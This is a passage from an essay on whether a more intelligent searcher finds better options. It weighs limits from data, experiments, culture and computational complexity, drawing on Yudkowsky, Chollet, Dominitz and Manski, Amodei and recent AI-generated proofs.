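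Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, stayed closer to the original design and has not caught up with Stockfish. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish beat it by 57.5 points to 42.5 in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. A list on the forum page *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) shows Leela losing six finals in a row, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. In 2026 Leela didn't reach the final, and Stockfish won its twelfth consecutive title, according to Chessdom. A learned evaluator helps, but the best program also searches a great many positions.

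AlphaZero is good evidence that learning can shorten a search, but its skill was narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the rules gave every copy a perfect model in which failures had almost no consequences. They also warned that systems of this kind often fail when a task changes slightly.

### Options the weaker searcher doesn't know exist

The stronger searcher described so far looks in the same space as the weaker one and finds good options sooner. Yudkowsky thinks it may also use options that the weaker one would never consider. In his reply to Chollet, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person could suggest other ways to cool a house, but would not recognise the design as a solution, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the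 term "strong uncontainability" for cases like this, where the weaker party would not think of the option and would reject it if someone else proposed it.

This partly answers Kruel, because an unknown unknown for one searcher may be an ordinary option for another. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today. *Strong uncontainability*, which sets the example in the 10th century, notes that everyone involved was biologically *Homo sapiens*. The earlier people lacked five centuries or more of accumulated experiments, so the air conditioner illustrates the power of knowledge better than that of intelligence. Yudkowsky says the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar but much larger. That comparison comes closer to showing the effect of intelligence, although humans also have a culture to learn from.

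The number of such options remaining is uncertain and probably differs between domains. Noughts and crosses has none, since a person who knows the basic strategy can draw with any opponent. *Strong uncontainability* gives chemistry as a case where known laws leave little room for surprises, since even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have already found surprising ways to influence one another. But surprise alone is poor evidence of superior intelligence. Arbital points out that a program may baffle people just because it searches a part of the space they find difficult, while being less competent overall.

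The 2025 post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* argues, with five examples, that people underestimate what even humans can do. Trevor Rainbolt can name the country in a photograph of bare sky or pavement. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his drug trafficking business from prison. Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York from memory after 20 minutes in a helicopter. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents while blindfolded. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone. The post concludes that if people find these feats astonishing, a superintelligence will astonish them more.

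Readers offered other explanations for the feats. Rainbolt credits deliberate practice, and the video in the post collects his best guesses. Guzmán had money for bribes and a brother to run the cartel. Bank robbers surrounded by police often have good reasons to surrender. Each of the five is also exceptional at only one thing, and several of the skills are easy for narrow programs. One reader argued that a system with all these abilities would be completely different. Another asked for examples of very smart people who had acquired several of them, and nobody in the discussion gave any. The post makes it reasonable to distrust confident claims that something is impossible, but it gives little reason to think that intelligence made the feats possible.

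### Is the view true by definition?

When a reader doubted that Guzmán's success was due to intelligence, the post's author replied that persuasion and finding one's way through a network of adversaries are both forms of intelligence. If every ability that gets results counts as intelligence, then it's trivially true that intelligence gets results.

The same risk exists in more careful definitions, such as Legg and Hutter's, which MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopts as the "optimization power" concept. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes an older definition from the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who call intelligence the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. By that definition, a superintelligence must search well. But if a machine chose badly among turbine designs, the definition would only imply that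 it was less intelligent than people had thought, at least about turbines.

Yudkowsky partly answers the charge of circularity. An observer can use some of a system's past behaviour to estimate what it wants and how powerful it is, and then predict further results. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he adds that the gain in accuracy must be large enough to justify assuming a mind is at work. Anyone who had watched Deep Blue could predict that it would beat an ordinary player, without being able to predict its moves. That prediction could have turned out false, so it isn't circular. But it covers only chess, and extending it to turbines requires evidence that systems that search well in some spaces also search well in others.

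Some carry-over is plausible because the world has regularities that appear in many problems. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet illustrates this with coins. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of landing heads. A rule that always answers 73% is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule nearly matches it after a couple of hundred tosses, and also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, for which the fixed rule stays badly wrong. A person can go further and notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for every toss. None of these methods beats guessing on a fair coin. On sequences with a pattern, though, some methods work across a wider range than others, and an observer can establish this before giving them a new sequence.

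The coins show that general learners are possible, but not how large their advantage is when choosing turbine designs or research programmes. To find that out, we need to compare a system's raw capability on other tasks with the choices it then makes, as described earlier. If a system with outstanding scores in mathematics and programming kept choosing poor research projects, a defender of Yudkowsky's definition could say that it had never been as intelligent as its scores suggested. That reply would be consistent with the definition, but anyone who had used those scores to predict the system's choices would still have been wrong.

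## The view that data, experiments and inherited knowledge set the pace

AlphaZero could learn by playing itself because the result of every game could be determined from the rules of chess with very little computation. A doctor choosing between treatments has no such source of results, and neither does a physicist choosing between theories that fit all the existing measurements. People who hold the third view accept that a more capable searcher makes better use of what it has, but they argue that outside games it soon runs short of data, time for experiments, or knowledge that earlier generations gained by trial and error.

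### When the data cannot rank the options

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski formalized this view in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which first appeared in September 2025. They study identification problems, which are gaps in the evidence that remain however much data of the same kind anyone collects. A decision-maker chooses from a set C of possible actions without knowing which state in a set S the world is in. Action c in state s produces a welfare of w(c, s). One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state in S and better in at least one. Computation can find and discard the dominated actions, but several actions usually remain. The best of these generally depends on the true state, which more computation can't reveal.

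Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. Doctors gave treatment A to 800 of them, of whom 400 recovered, and treatment B to the other 200, of whom 180 recovered. The hospital must pick one treatment for future patients, who will be just like the past ones. B looks much better, with a recovery rate of 90% against 50%, but the doctors may have given it to the patients who were least ill. Nobody can observe how the patients on A would have done on B, or the reverse. If all 1,000 had taken A, the same 400 would have recovered, plus between 0 and 200 of the others, so A's recovery rate for the whole group is between 40% and 60%. By the same reasoning, B's is between 18% and 98%.

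| Treatment | Worst case | Best case | Most that choosing it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 58 points |
| B | 18% | 98% | 42 points |

The hospital can discard a third treatment that always cures 35% of such patients, because A cures at least 40%. But neither A nor B dominates the other. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is A. The minimax-regret rule picks the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice in its worst case. Choosing A could fall short by 58 percentage points, if A cures 40% and B would have cured 98%. Choosing B could fall short by at most 42, so this rule picks B.

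A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible states and picks the option with the highest expected recovery rate. Suppose she expects that half of the patients who took B would have recovered on A, which makes A's expected recovery rate 50%. She will then choose B only if she expects that more than 40% of the patients who took A would have recovered on B. Two Bayesians with different expectations can therefore choose differently. Decision theory gives no general reason to prefer one of these rules. Ten times as many records of the same kind would not narrow either range.

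The range can be even wider in practice. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, with no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Credible assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the hospital has good reason to think that at least 60% of the patients on A would have recovered on B, which is 30 points below the observed 90%. B's range then shrinks to between 66% and 98%. Its worst case is now better than A's best case, so all three rules favor B. Someone who understood the disease, or knew how the doctors had allocated the treatments, might have grounds for such an assumption. Dominitz and Manski treat intelligence as the ability to specify a realistic set S, which includes every state that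 may be true and excludes those that credible information rules out.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI on its current path will do this better than people. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning methods usually fill gaps by assuming that the missing data resemble the observed data. But that is a statistical convention, and an AI system that has read how the hospital allocated its treatments need not follow it. They did not test any system on such a problem, and they allow that a different kind of AI might someday find an approach that people can't currently imagine.

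This limit differs from Kruel's. The hospital can list every option and every possible recovery rate, so it faces no unknown unknowns, but it still can't work out which treatment is better. It could find out by assigning the treatments at random, as long as patients took what they were assigned and stayed in the trial.

### Situation, culture and tools

Chollet argued in 2017 that the searcher's surroundings set the limit. His essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which MIRI quotes at length alongside Yudkowsky's reply, describes intelligence as part of a system that includes body, environment and culture. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company don't learn language later. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages over all conceivable problems. He argues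 that most human ability is in books, computers and institutions, so improving only the brain is like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He adds that if a superhuman brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the world's major problems.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and attribute intelligence to an agent and its context together, because the agent generally won't perform equally well in a different context. This is partly a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence", and it doesn't settle how much better one agent would do than another in the same context.

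Yudkowsky replied that no major writer on the subject thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its environment. A learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot, and getting it needn't take decades. Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that develop without company, and the fate of feral children doesn't measure how much information culture supplies. The range of human ability doesn't reveal much about what lies beyond it either, because even Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times the size of anyone else's. People can build rockets, for example, though even the smartest chimpanzee can't. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which started without any human games and learned in three days to play Go better than anyone.

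His distinction between some experience and a lot of it undermines Chollet's argument from principle, but leaves open how much experience important problems require. The AlphaGo Zero example doesn't answer that question, because data is unusually easy to generate in Go. The essay *Limits to Learning* points out that self-play gave the program virtually unlimited games, so the size of its network was the only practical constraint. Yudkowsky also compares the growth of civilisation to self-play, since people had no aliens to learn from. But people learned from harvests, voyages and epidemics, which they couldn't repeat millions of times in three days, as AlphaGo Zero could with games of Go.

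In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals changed history. But he thought that more and faster minds, even average ones, would speed up science. He also rejected Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear, because each advance provides tools for the next. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that progress had been linear in recent decades, but blamed bureaucracy.

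### What culture has already found

*Limits to Learning* takes its case from *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich's 2015 book on human evolution and culture, which argues that humans outdo other primates mainly because they copy what others have worked out. Many Arctic explorers starved or died because they didn't know how the Inuit built igloos, hunted and made clothing. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, although Hindu-Arabic numerals are easy to learn and much better for arithmetic. The engineers behind the Moon landings drew on knowledge accumulated over millennia and had a budget that allowed for failed rockets.

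The Arctic example is the most useful because the explorers and the Inuit had much the same options. Both had snow and animals to work with, yet the intelligent explorers didn't find solutions that the Inuit already knew, at least not before the food ran out. The essay also presents a choice between having all the research papers of the next fifty years and having an IQ of 200. Many would take the papers, but those will be the product of fifty years of thinking as well as experiments, so the choice doesn't separate the value of thinking from the value of experiments.

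The essay's boldest claim is that humans and chimpanzees hardly differ in individual intelligence, and that humans are ahead because they have an inborn drive to imitate. But absorbing a culture is itself an ability that depends on the brain. One reader objected that some people are far better than others at copying ideas and putting them to new uses. The author replied that even John von Neumann did fairly incremental work and never thought of putting wheels on a suitcase. The author also accepts that a bigger model learns more from the same data, though with diminishing returns.

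AI systems inherit culture too. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no computer could evaluate all the combinations in a realistic decision, but that language models can still focus on what is relevant because they have absorbed human knowledge and values from text. Inherited knowledge then works as a heuristic, and a language model starts with more of it than any one person could read. The argument from culture therefore applies mainly to knowledge that is unwritten or still undiscovered.

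### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that people ask the same question about intelligence. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that may run short when intelligence is plentiful:

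- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, rules for clinical trials and reluctance to change habits.
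- Physical laws set absolute limits, including the speed of light.

Time spent waiting for results limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for results. If the researchers thought a hundred times as fast, it would take just over four years, and no further increase in speed could bring it below four. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. On this simple model, that would be right if waiting took up only about 2% of a project done at human speed. Research done entirely on computers might come close to that, since fast thinkers could choose smaller experiments, but a drug trial could not.

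Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time, as intelligence finds ways around all of them except the laws of physics. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks they may loosen further than he expects. The commenter doubts that anyone could be confident a bottleneck has no way round it if far more intellectual labour were available than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. That is a good reason not to treat today's delays as permanent, but it doesn't help estimate how long finding a way round them would take.

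### Finding an option and having the power to use it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that human power comes from tools and knowledge rather than biology. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their conclusion that people would still have work to do in a world with superintelligent AI, much of it controlling the AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, similarly observes that physicists don't run the world. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

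Trevithick found an excellent design but lacked the means to profit from it, so his poverty isn't evidence that he chose badly. The distinction between intelligence and power therefore tells us more about what a superintelligence could do than about how well it could choose. Power does affect the search for good options, though, because money and authority provide laboratories, patients and permission to run trials. One reader told Patel that thousands of copies of a capable system, working together, could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. Such a group might acquire resources quickly, but it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

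### How far better experiments move the limit

Amodei argues that AI could do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing instruments, in response to people who think it can only analyse existing data. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and a test takes a month. Testing the samples one after another could take 999 months. A better experimenter gives each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each sample goes into the mixtures for the digits where its number has a 1. The experimenter tests all ten mixtures at once and can identify the contaminated sample after a month, because the positive results show which digits of its number are 1s. Someone with 1,000 test kits could also finish in a month by testing every sample separately at the same time. The better design therefore saves 990 kits, but getting the answer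 in less than a month would require a faster kind of test.

Researchers do invent faster tests and better instruments. Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks greater intelligence could make them at least ten times as frequent, because a few researchers make them repeatedly and many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. They spent part of that time on experiments to establish what CRISPR did, so better thinking could have removed only some of the delay.

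He predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, but is very sceptical of getting 100 years' worth in one. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If five experiments take four years each and each depends on the one before, the series takes 20 years. Running a thousand such series side by side gives more chances of success, but none of them finishes sooner. A planner who could describe every possible follow-up in advance could instead run all the experiments at once and wait only four years. That would take 31 experiments if each stage had two possible results, and 11,111 if each had ten.

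Better drug candidates can also make trials shorter. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. So if greater intelligence produces drugs with large, quick effects, it also reduces the time needed to test them.

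This helps much less where the outcome is slow. Climate scientists have only one climate history to learn from, as Dominitz and Manski note, and can't run a second. Ageing takes decades, so Amodei suggests that the most important need there may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows early on whether a drug is slowing the process. Existing records might show that people with a low reading live longer. But they can't show that lowering the reading with a drug lengthens life, for the same reason that the hospital couldn't rank A and B from its records. Researchers have to give people the drug and wait to see how long they live, at least until trials of a few drugs have shown that the biomarker can be trusted.

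## Does computational hardness limit a more capable searcher?

A route planner with an accurate map needs no experiments. The distances already determine the shortest tour, so computation is the only obstacle. Some critics of predictions about superintelligence think this obstacle is enough on its own to limit a more capable searcher. Many planning problems are NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no method, however clever its inventor, can solve every case of such a problem quickly.

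### P, NP and NP-hardness

On 18 March 2003, the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes what followed. Anyone with the distances could confirm that the trip measured 855,597 units, but nobody knew whether any of the other possible trips, whose number has about 99,000 digits, was shorter. By June, researchers had proved that every trip measures at least 855,528 units, so a shorter one could save at most 69 units, or 0.008%. In May 2004, after computations that would have taken a single computer about 85 years, they proved that Helsgaun's trip was the shortest.

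Finding a good answer, checking it and proving that nothing beats it can take very different amounts of work. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with their size. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method always answers correctly in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of at most 855,597 units?" is a question of this kind, because the tour itself is the proof. A no answer may have no short proof, and it took 14 months to rule out any shorter tour.

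Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which is still open. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. His colleague Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

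A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating other problems into it. Suppose a tourist wants to visit each of n towns once and return to the first, using only direct trains. We can set the distance between two towns to 1 if a direct train connects them and 2 if none does. The trip is possible exactly when the shortest tour has length n. A fast way to find shortest tours would also tell the tourist whether the trip is possible, and similar translations exist for every other problem in NP.

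If P ≠ NP, no method for an NP-hard problem can be fast, exact and applicable to every case at once. A searcher that gives up any one of the three may still do very well.

### Walsh's argument

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, partly because, he argued, even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. If the best exact method for a problem takes 2^n steps for n variables, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, and one a million times as fast only about twenty more. Some problems cannot be solved at any speed, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

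Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that AI mostly relies on heuristics that work in practice. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, and that there will be classes of problems for which even a superhuman intelligence can't find good approximate solutions.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern breaks arguments of this type into steps and considers each one doubtful or false. The steps about difficulty are that most tasks facing an intelligent agent are NP-hard or similar, that agents can solve such tasks only when they are small, and that the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Gwern also disputes Ramez Naam's model of how fast AI could improve itself, and the assumption that small advantages bring small rewards.

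### Typical cases and approximate answers

Satisfiability is a standard NP-hard problem in which the solver has to find a setting of many switches that meets every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of a few switches to be in a stated position. In the worst case, large problems are impractical to solve. Yet Gwern cites a planning program from 2012 that solved one with nearly 20 million switches and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible settings has about six million digits, but the program never had to undo a choice. Planning problems have a lot of structure. If a truck is at the depot at nine o'clock, it isn't anywhere else, so setting one switch settles many others.

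Researchers have also found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities, using lower bounds like the one for Sweden to rule out enormous groups of routes at once. These successes show that some large cases of NP-hard problems can be solved, but they are a biased sample, because people rarely publicise the cases on which their programs ran for months and found nothing. A solver that succeeds on one case of 85,900 cities may also fail on another of the same size.

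Accepting an approximate answer helps even more. Gwern's example is a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, for which a tour known by 2007 is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. If the shortest tour were 10,000 km long, a tour of this quality would be less than 5 km longer. This counts against Walsh, because the problem is NP-hard and people have found a near-optimal answer to a huge case of it. But it also means that even a superintelligence could not shorten that particular tour by as much as 0.05%.

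### Special knowledge, faster machines and different problems

Theorems about difficulty often concern a general problem, while a searcher may face a special case. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are whole-number exam scores from 0 to 100, a clerk can keep 101 tallies and go through the scores once. The theorem still holds, because the clerk uses information about the items that it leaves out. Similarly, someone who knows a delivery area or a family of molecules may have an easier problem than its general description suggests.

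Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as the speed of a computer or the quality of its code. Gwern points out that a human and a machine can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in what they can do. How much extra speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If a method takes n² steps, a thousandfold increase in speed allows problems about 32 times as large. If it takes 2^n steps, the same increase allows only about ten more variables, as in Walsh's argument. Differences in speed are therefore a good reason to reject the claim that all agents perform alike, but extra speed helps little where the work really does double with each variable.

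A better method can achieve far more than a faster machine. Measuring every route through 25 cities at a billion routes a second would take about ten million years, as calculated earlier. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that needs roughly n² × 2^n steps for n cities. For each group of cities and each possible last stop, it keeps only the shortest way to visit that group and end there. Two partial routes that cover the same cities and end at the same place can continue in exactly the same ways, so the longer one can't be part of the shortest full route. At a billion steps a second, the method takes about 21 seconds for 25 cities. Its running time still grows exponentially, and 60 cities would take about 130,000 years. But a searcher who thought of it would solve the 25-city problem more than ten trillion times faster than one who measured every route, and no theorem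 rules out that gain.

A searcher can also change the problem. Warehouse owners who find it hard to build robots that navigate like people can put barcodes on the floor. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post, planting hardware in them and obtaining keys through the courts. The encryption stayed as hard to break as before, but the agency got the messages without breaking it. These alternatives require some power over the surroundings, which a system that could only read a coded message and think about it would not have.

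### When experts are wrong about hardness

Many statements about difficulty rest on unproved assumptions, and Gwern notes that some may turn out false. This happened in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition mentions at most three switches. The hypothesis was that even the best possible method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with AI-generated algorithms whose number of steps grows more slowly than that. The algorithms can also count all the solutions, which is generally harder than finding one.

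The change from 2^n to 2^√n illustrates the speedup, though the actual running-time formulas are different. For 10,000 switches, it reduces the number of steps from 2^10,000 to 2^100, which would still take a computer that performs a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. The new algorithms don't run in polynomial time, so they don't show that P = NP. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic's paper expressly makes no claim about solving such formulas in practice.

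Still, hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that particular problems have no faster methods. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that the refutation surprised Paturi, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. When experts fail to find a faster method, that is evidence that none exists, but they would also fail if one existed and was too difficult for them to find.

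### Problems that resist approximation

Another AI proof in the same month strengthened the case for limits. It concerned approximation, where Gwern's replies are most persuasive and where Walsh had said heuristics would also fail.

The tourist's train problem shows how finding an approximate answer can be as hard as finding an exact one. This time, every pair of towns without a direct train gets a distance of 1,000 × n. If the trip by train is possible, the best tour has length n, and any tour that uses a missing connection is more than a thousand times as long. With a fast method that always came within a factor of a thousand, the tourist could therefore find out whether the trip is possible. The same argument works for any other factor, so if the distances can be arbitrary, no fast method can guarantee a fixed factor unless P = NP. Approximation is easier on real maps, because going straight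 to a town is never longer than going there through another one.

In the Max-Cut problem, the limit lies between these extremes. Suppose a manager wants to divide people into two teams with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite teams. Tossing a coin for each person separates half of the rival pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that separates, on average, at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the best possible division.

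Take five people seated in a circle, each a rival of both neighbours. The best division separates four of the five pairs, because teams can't alternate all the way around an odd circle. The method begins by giving each person an arrow of length 1 from a common centre, in a space with as many dimensions as necessary. A pair whose arrows are at an angle θ gets the score

(1 − cos θ) / 2,

which is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The program chooses the arrows that make the total score as high as possible. An ordinary division into teams is the special case in which every arrow points in one of two opposite directions, so the highest total can't be less than the number of pairs that the best division separates. For the five people, the best arrangement puts each pair of rivals at 144°, and the total score is 4.52.

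The program then cuts the space in two with a random plane through the centre and puts everyone whose arrow lies on the same side on the same team. The plane separates a pair whose arrows are at angle θ with probability θ/180°. At 144° the probability is 0.8, so on average the plane separates four of the five pairs, the maximum possible. The ratio of probability to score is lowest at about 134°, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845, giving 0.878. The guarantee therefore holds for every possible pattern of rivalries.

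For three decades, nobody knew whether a cleverer method could guarantee a ratio above 0.878. In August 2026, *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* summarized what was known. Johan Håstad had shown that guaranteeing any fixed ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Between 0.878 and 0.941, the evidence of hardness depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

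The conjecture concerns a problem of colouring points subject to constraints. Each constraint links two points and, once one is coloured, allows only one colour for the other. If some colouring satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find one by picking a point, trying each colour in turn and following the constraints from point to point. The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard once even a few constraints have to fail. Under the conjecture, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the constraints from cases in which none satisfies more than 1%, however much closer the two figures are brought to 100% and zero.

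OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation than the standard technique provides is NP-hard to find. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told him that OpenAI had also released direct proofs for Max-Cut and other constraint problems that don't use the conjecture. Unless P = NP, then, no fast method can guarantee a fixed ratio for Max-Cut above the one that Goemans and Williamson achieved.

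Walsh was right that heuristics have limits, at least if P ≠ NP. Two people found the best possible guarantee for Max-Cut in 1995, and a superintelligence could not improve on it with a fast method. But the guarantee is about worst cases. In the example of the five rivals, the method finds the best division, and on many other patterns a good program may come much closer to the best than the guaranteed 0.878. We can't tell from the theorem which patterns those are, or whether a more capable searcher would do better on the ones that matter to the manager.

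Other problems are hard to solve even approximately. In the closest vector problem, the searcher must find the point on a regular, many-dimensional grid that is nearest to a given position. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that finding even an approximate answer is hard when the permitted error factor grows as a power of the problem's size. The question is related to codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The designers of these codes want problems that stay difficult for any attacker, however intelligent.

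All these limits would disappear if P turned out to equal NP, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved a limit that would remain. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each formula written out in full is a sum of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. A shortcut called Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in a couple of thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, because as the table grows, the number of steps must eventually exceed every fixed power of its size. This applies to any sequence of such steps a superintelligence could design, even a separate one for each size of table.

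### A better method that nobody had found

Having very many options doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Suppose a factory with limited materials is deciding how much of each of 300 products to make, and its profit and material use for each product are proportional to the amount made. The permitted plans in this linear programming problem form a many-sided solid in 300 dimensions, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. Even a cube in 300 dimensions has about 10^90 corners, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the solid has no dents, so a corner with no better neighbour is the best of all. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, keeps moving to a better neighbour until there isn't one. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), the researcher Sophie Huiberts says of the method's speed that "nobody's seen it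 not be fast".

Proving that linear programming is always fast was harder. Leonid Khachiyan did so in 1979, using a different method to show that it belongs to P. But the number of arithmetic steps in his method depends on how many digits the figures have. Replacing 3 tonnes of steel with 3.14159 tonnes can add steps as well as make each step longer. In a strongly polynomial method, the number of steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the search for such a method in his list of problems for the 21st century. Specialists were still proving special cases in 2024, such as the one in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries*.

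On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm for the general case. Many capable people had failed to find this better method in the 47 years since Khachiyan's result, which is good evidence that a more capable searcher can find valuable methods that people have missed. However, the immediate gain is a better guarantee. Existing programs already find the best plans for factories, and a better guarantee doesn't necessarily make a method faster on the problems factories have.

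The same release contained a negative result about the simplex method. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that any two corners of such a solid are joined by a fairly short path along the edges, with length at most a fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. The conjecture is false, so a program that only walks from corner to corner can't always be fast. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the result's practical relevance limited. An AI system told her that the smallest solid in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Simplex programs used in practice also change the limits of the problem very slightly as they work, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that versions that do this run in polynomial time. Even if one method is proved to be slow, another method, or a small modification of the same one, may still be fast.

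People also find better methods, sometimes after long gaps. Linear programming becomes NP-hard when the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of sofas a factory should make. Hendrik Lenstra published the first general algorithm for this problem in 1983. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Approach New Speed Limit for Seminal Problem* (2024) reports that Victor Reis and Thomas Rothvoss made the first major improvement in nearly 40 years. Their method still takes exponential time, but it is almost as fast as a method for problems in which every variable is either 0 or 1.

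Sometimes the best known method is already as good as possible in one respect. The fastest known way to multiply two n-by-n matrices used to take time proportional to about n^2.37 for large n. OpenAI reduced the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method of the usual arithmetical kind can achieve a lower one. A more intelligent searcher therefore couldn't lower the exponent with methods of that kind, but could still find ones that run faster on matrices of ordinary size.

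### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion using a broader result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search in 1997. An objective function gives every option a score. When results are averaged over all possible objective functions, any two search methods that never repeat an option do equally well after the same number of tries. On this average, even the most capable searcher does no better than one that picks untried options at random.

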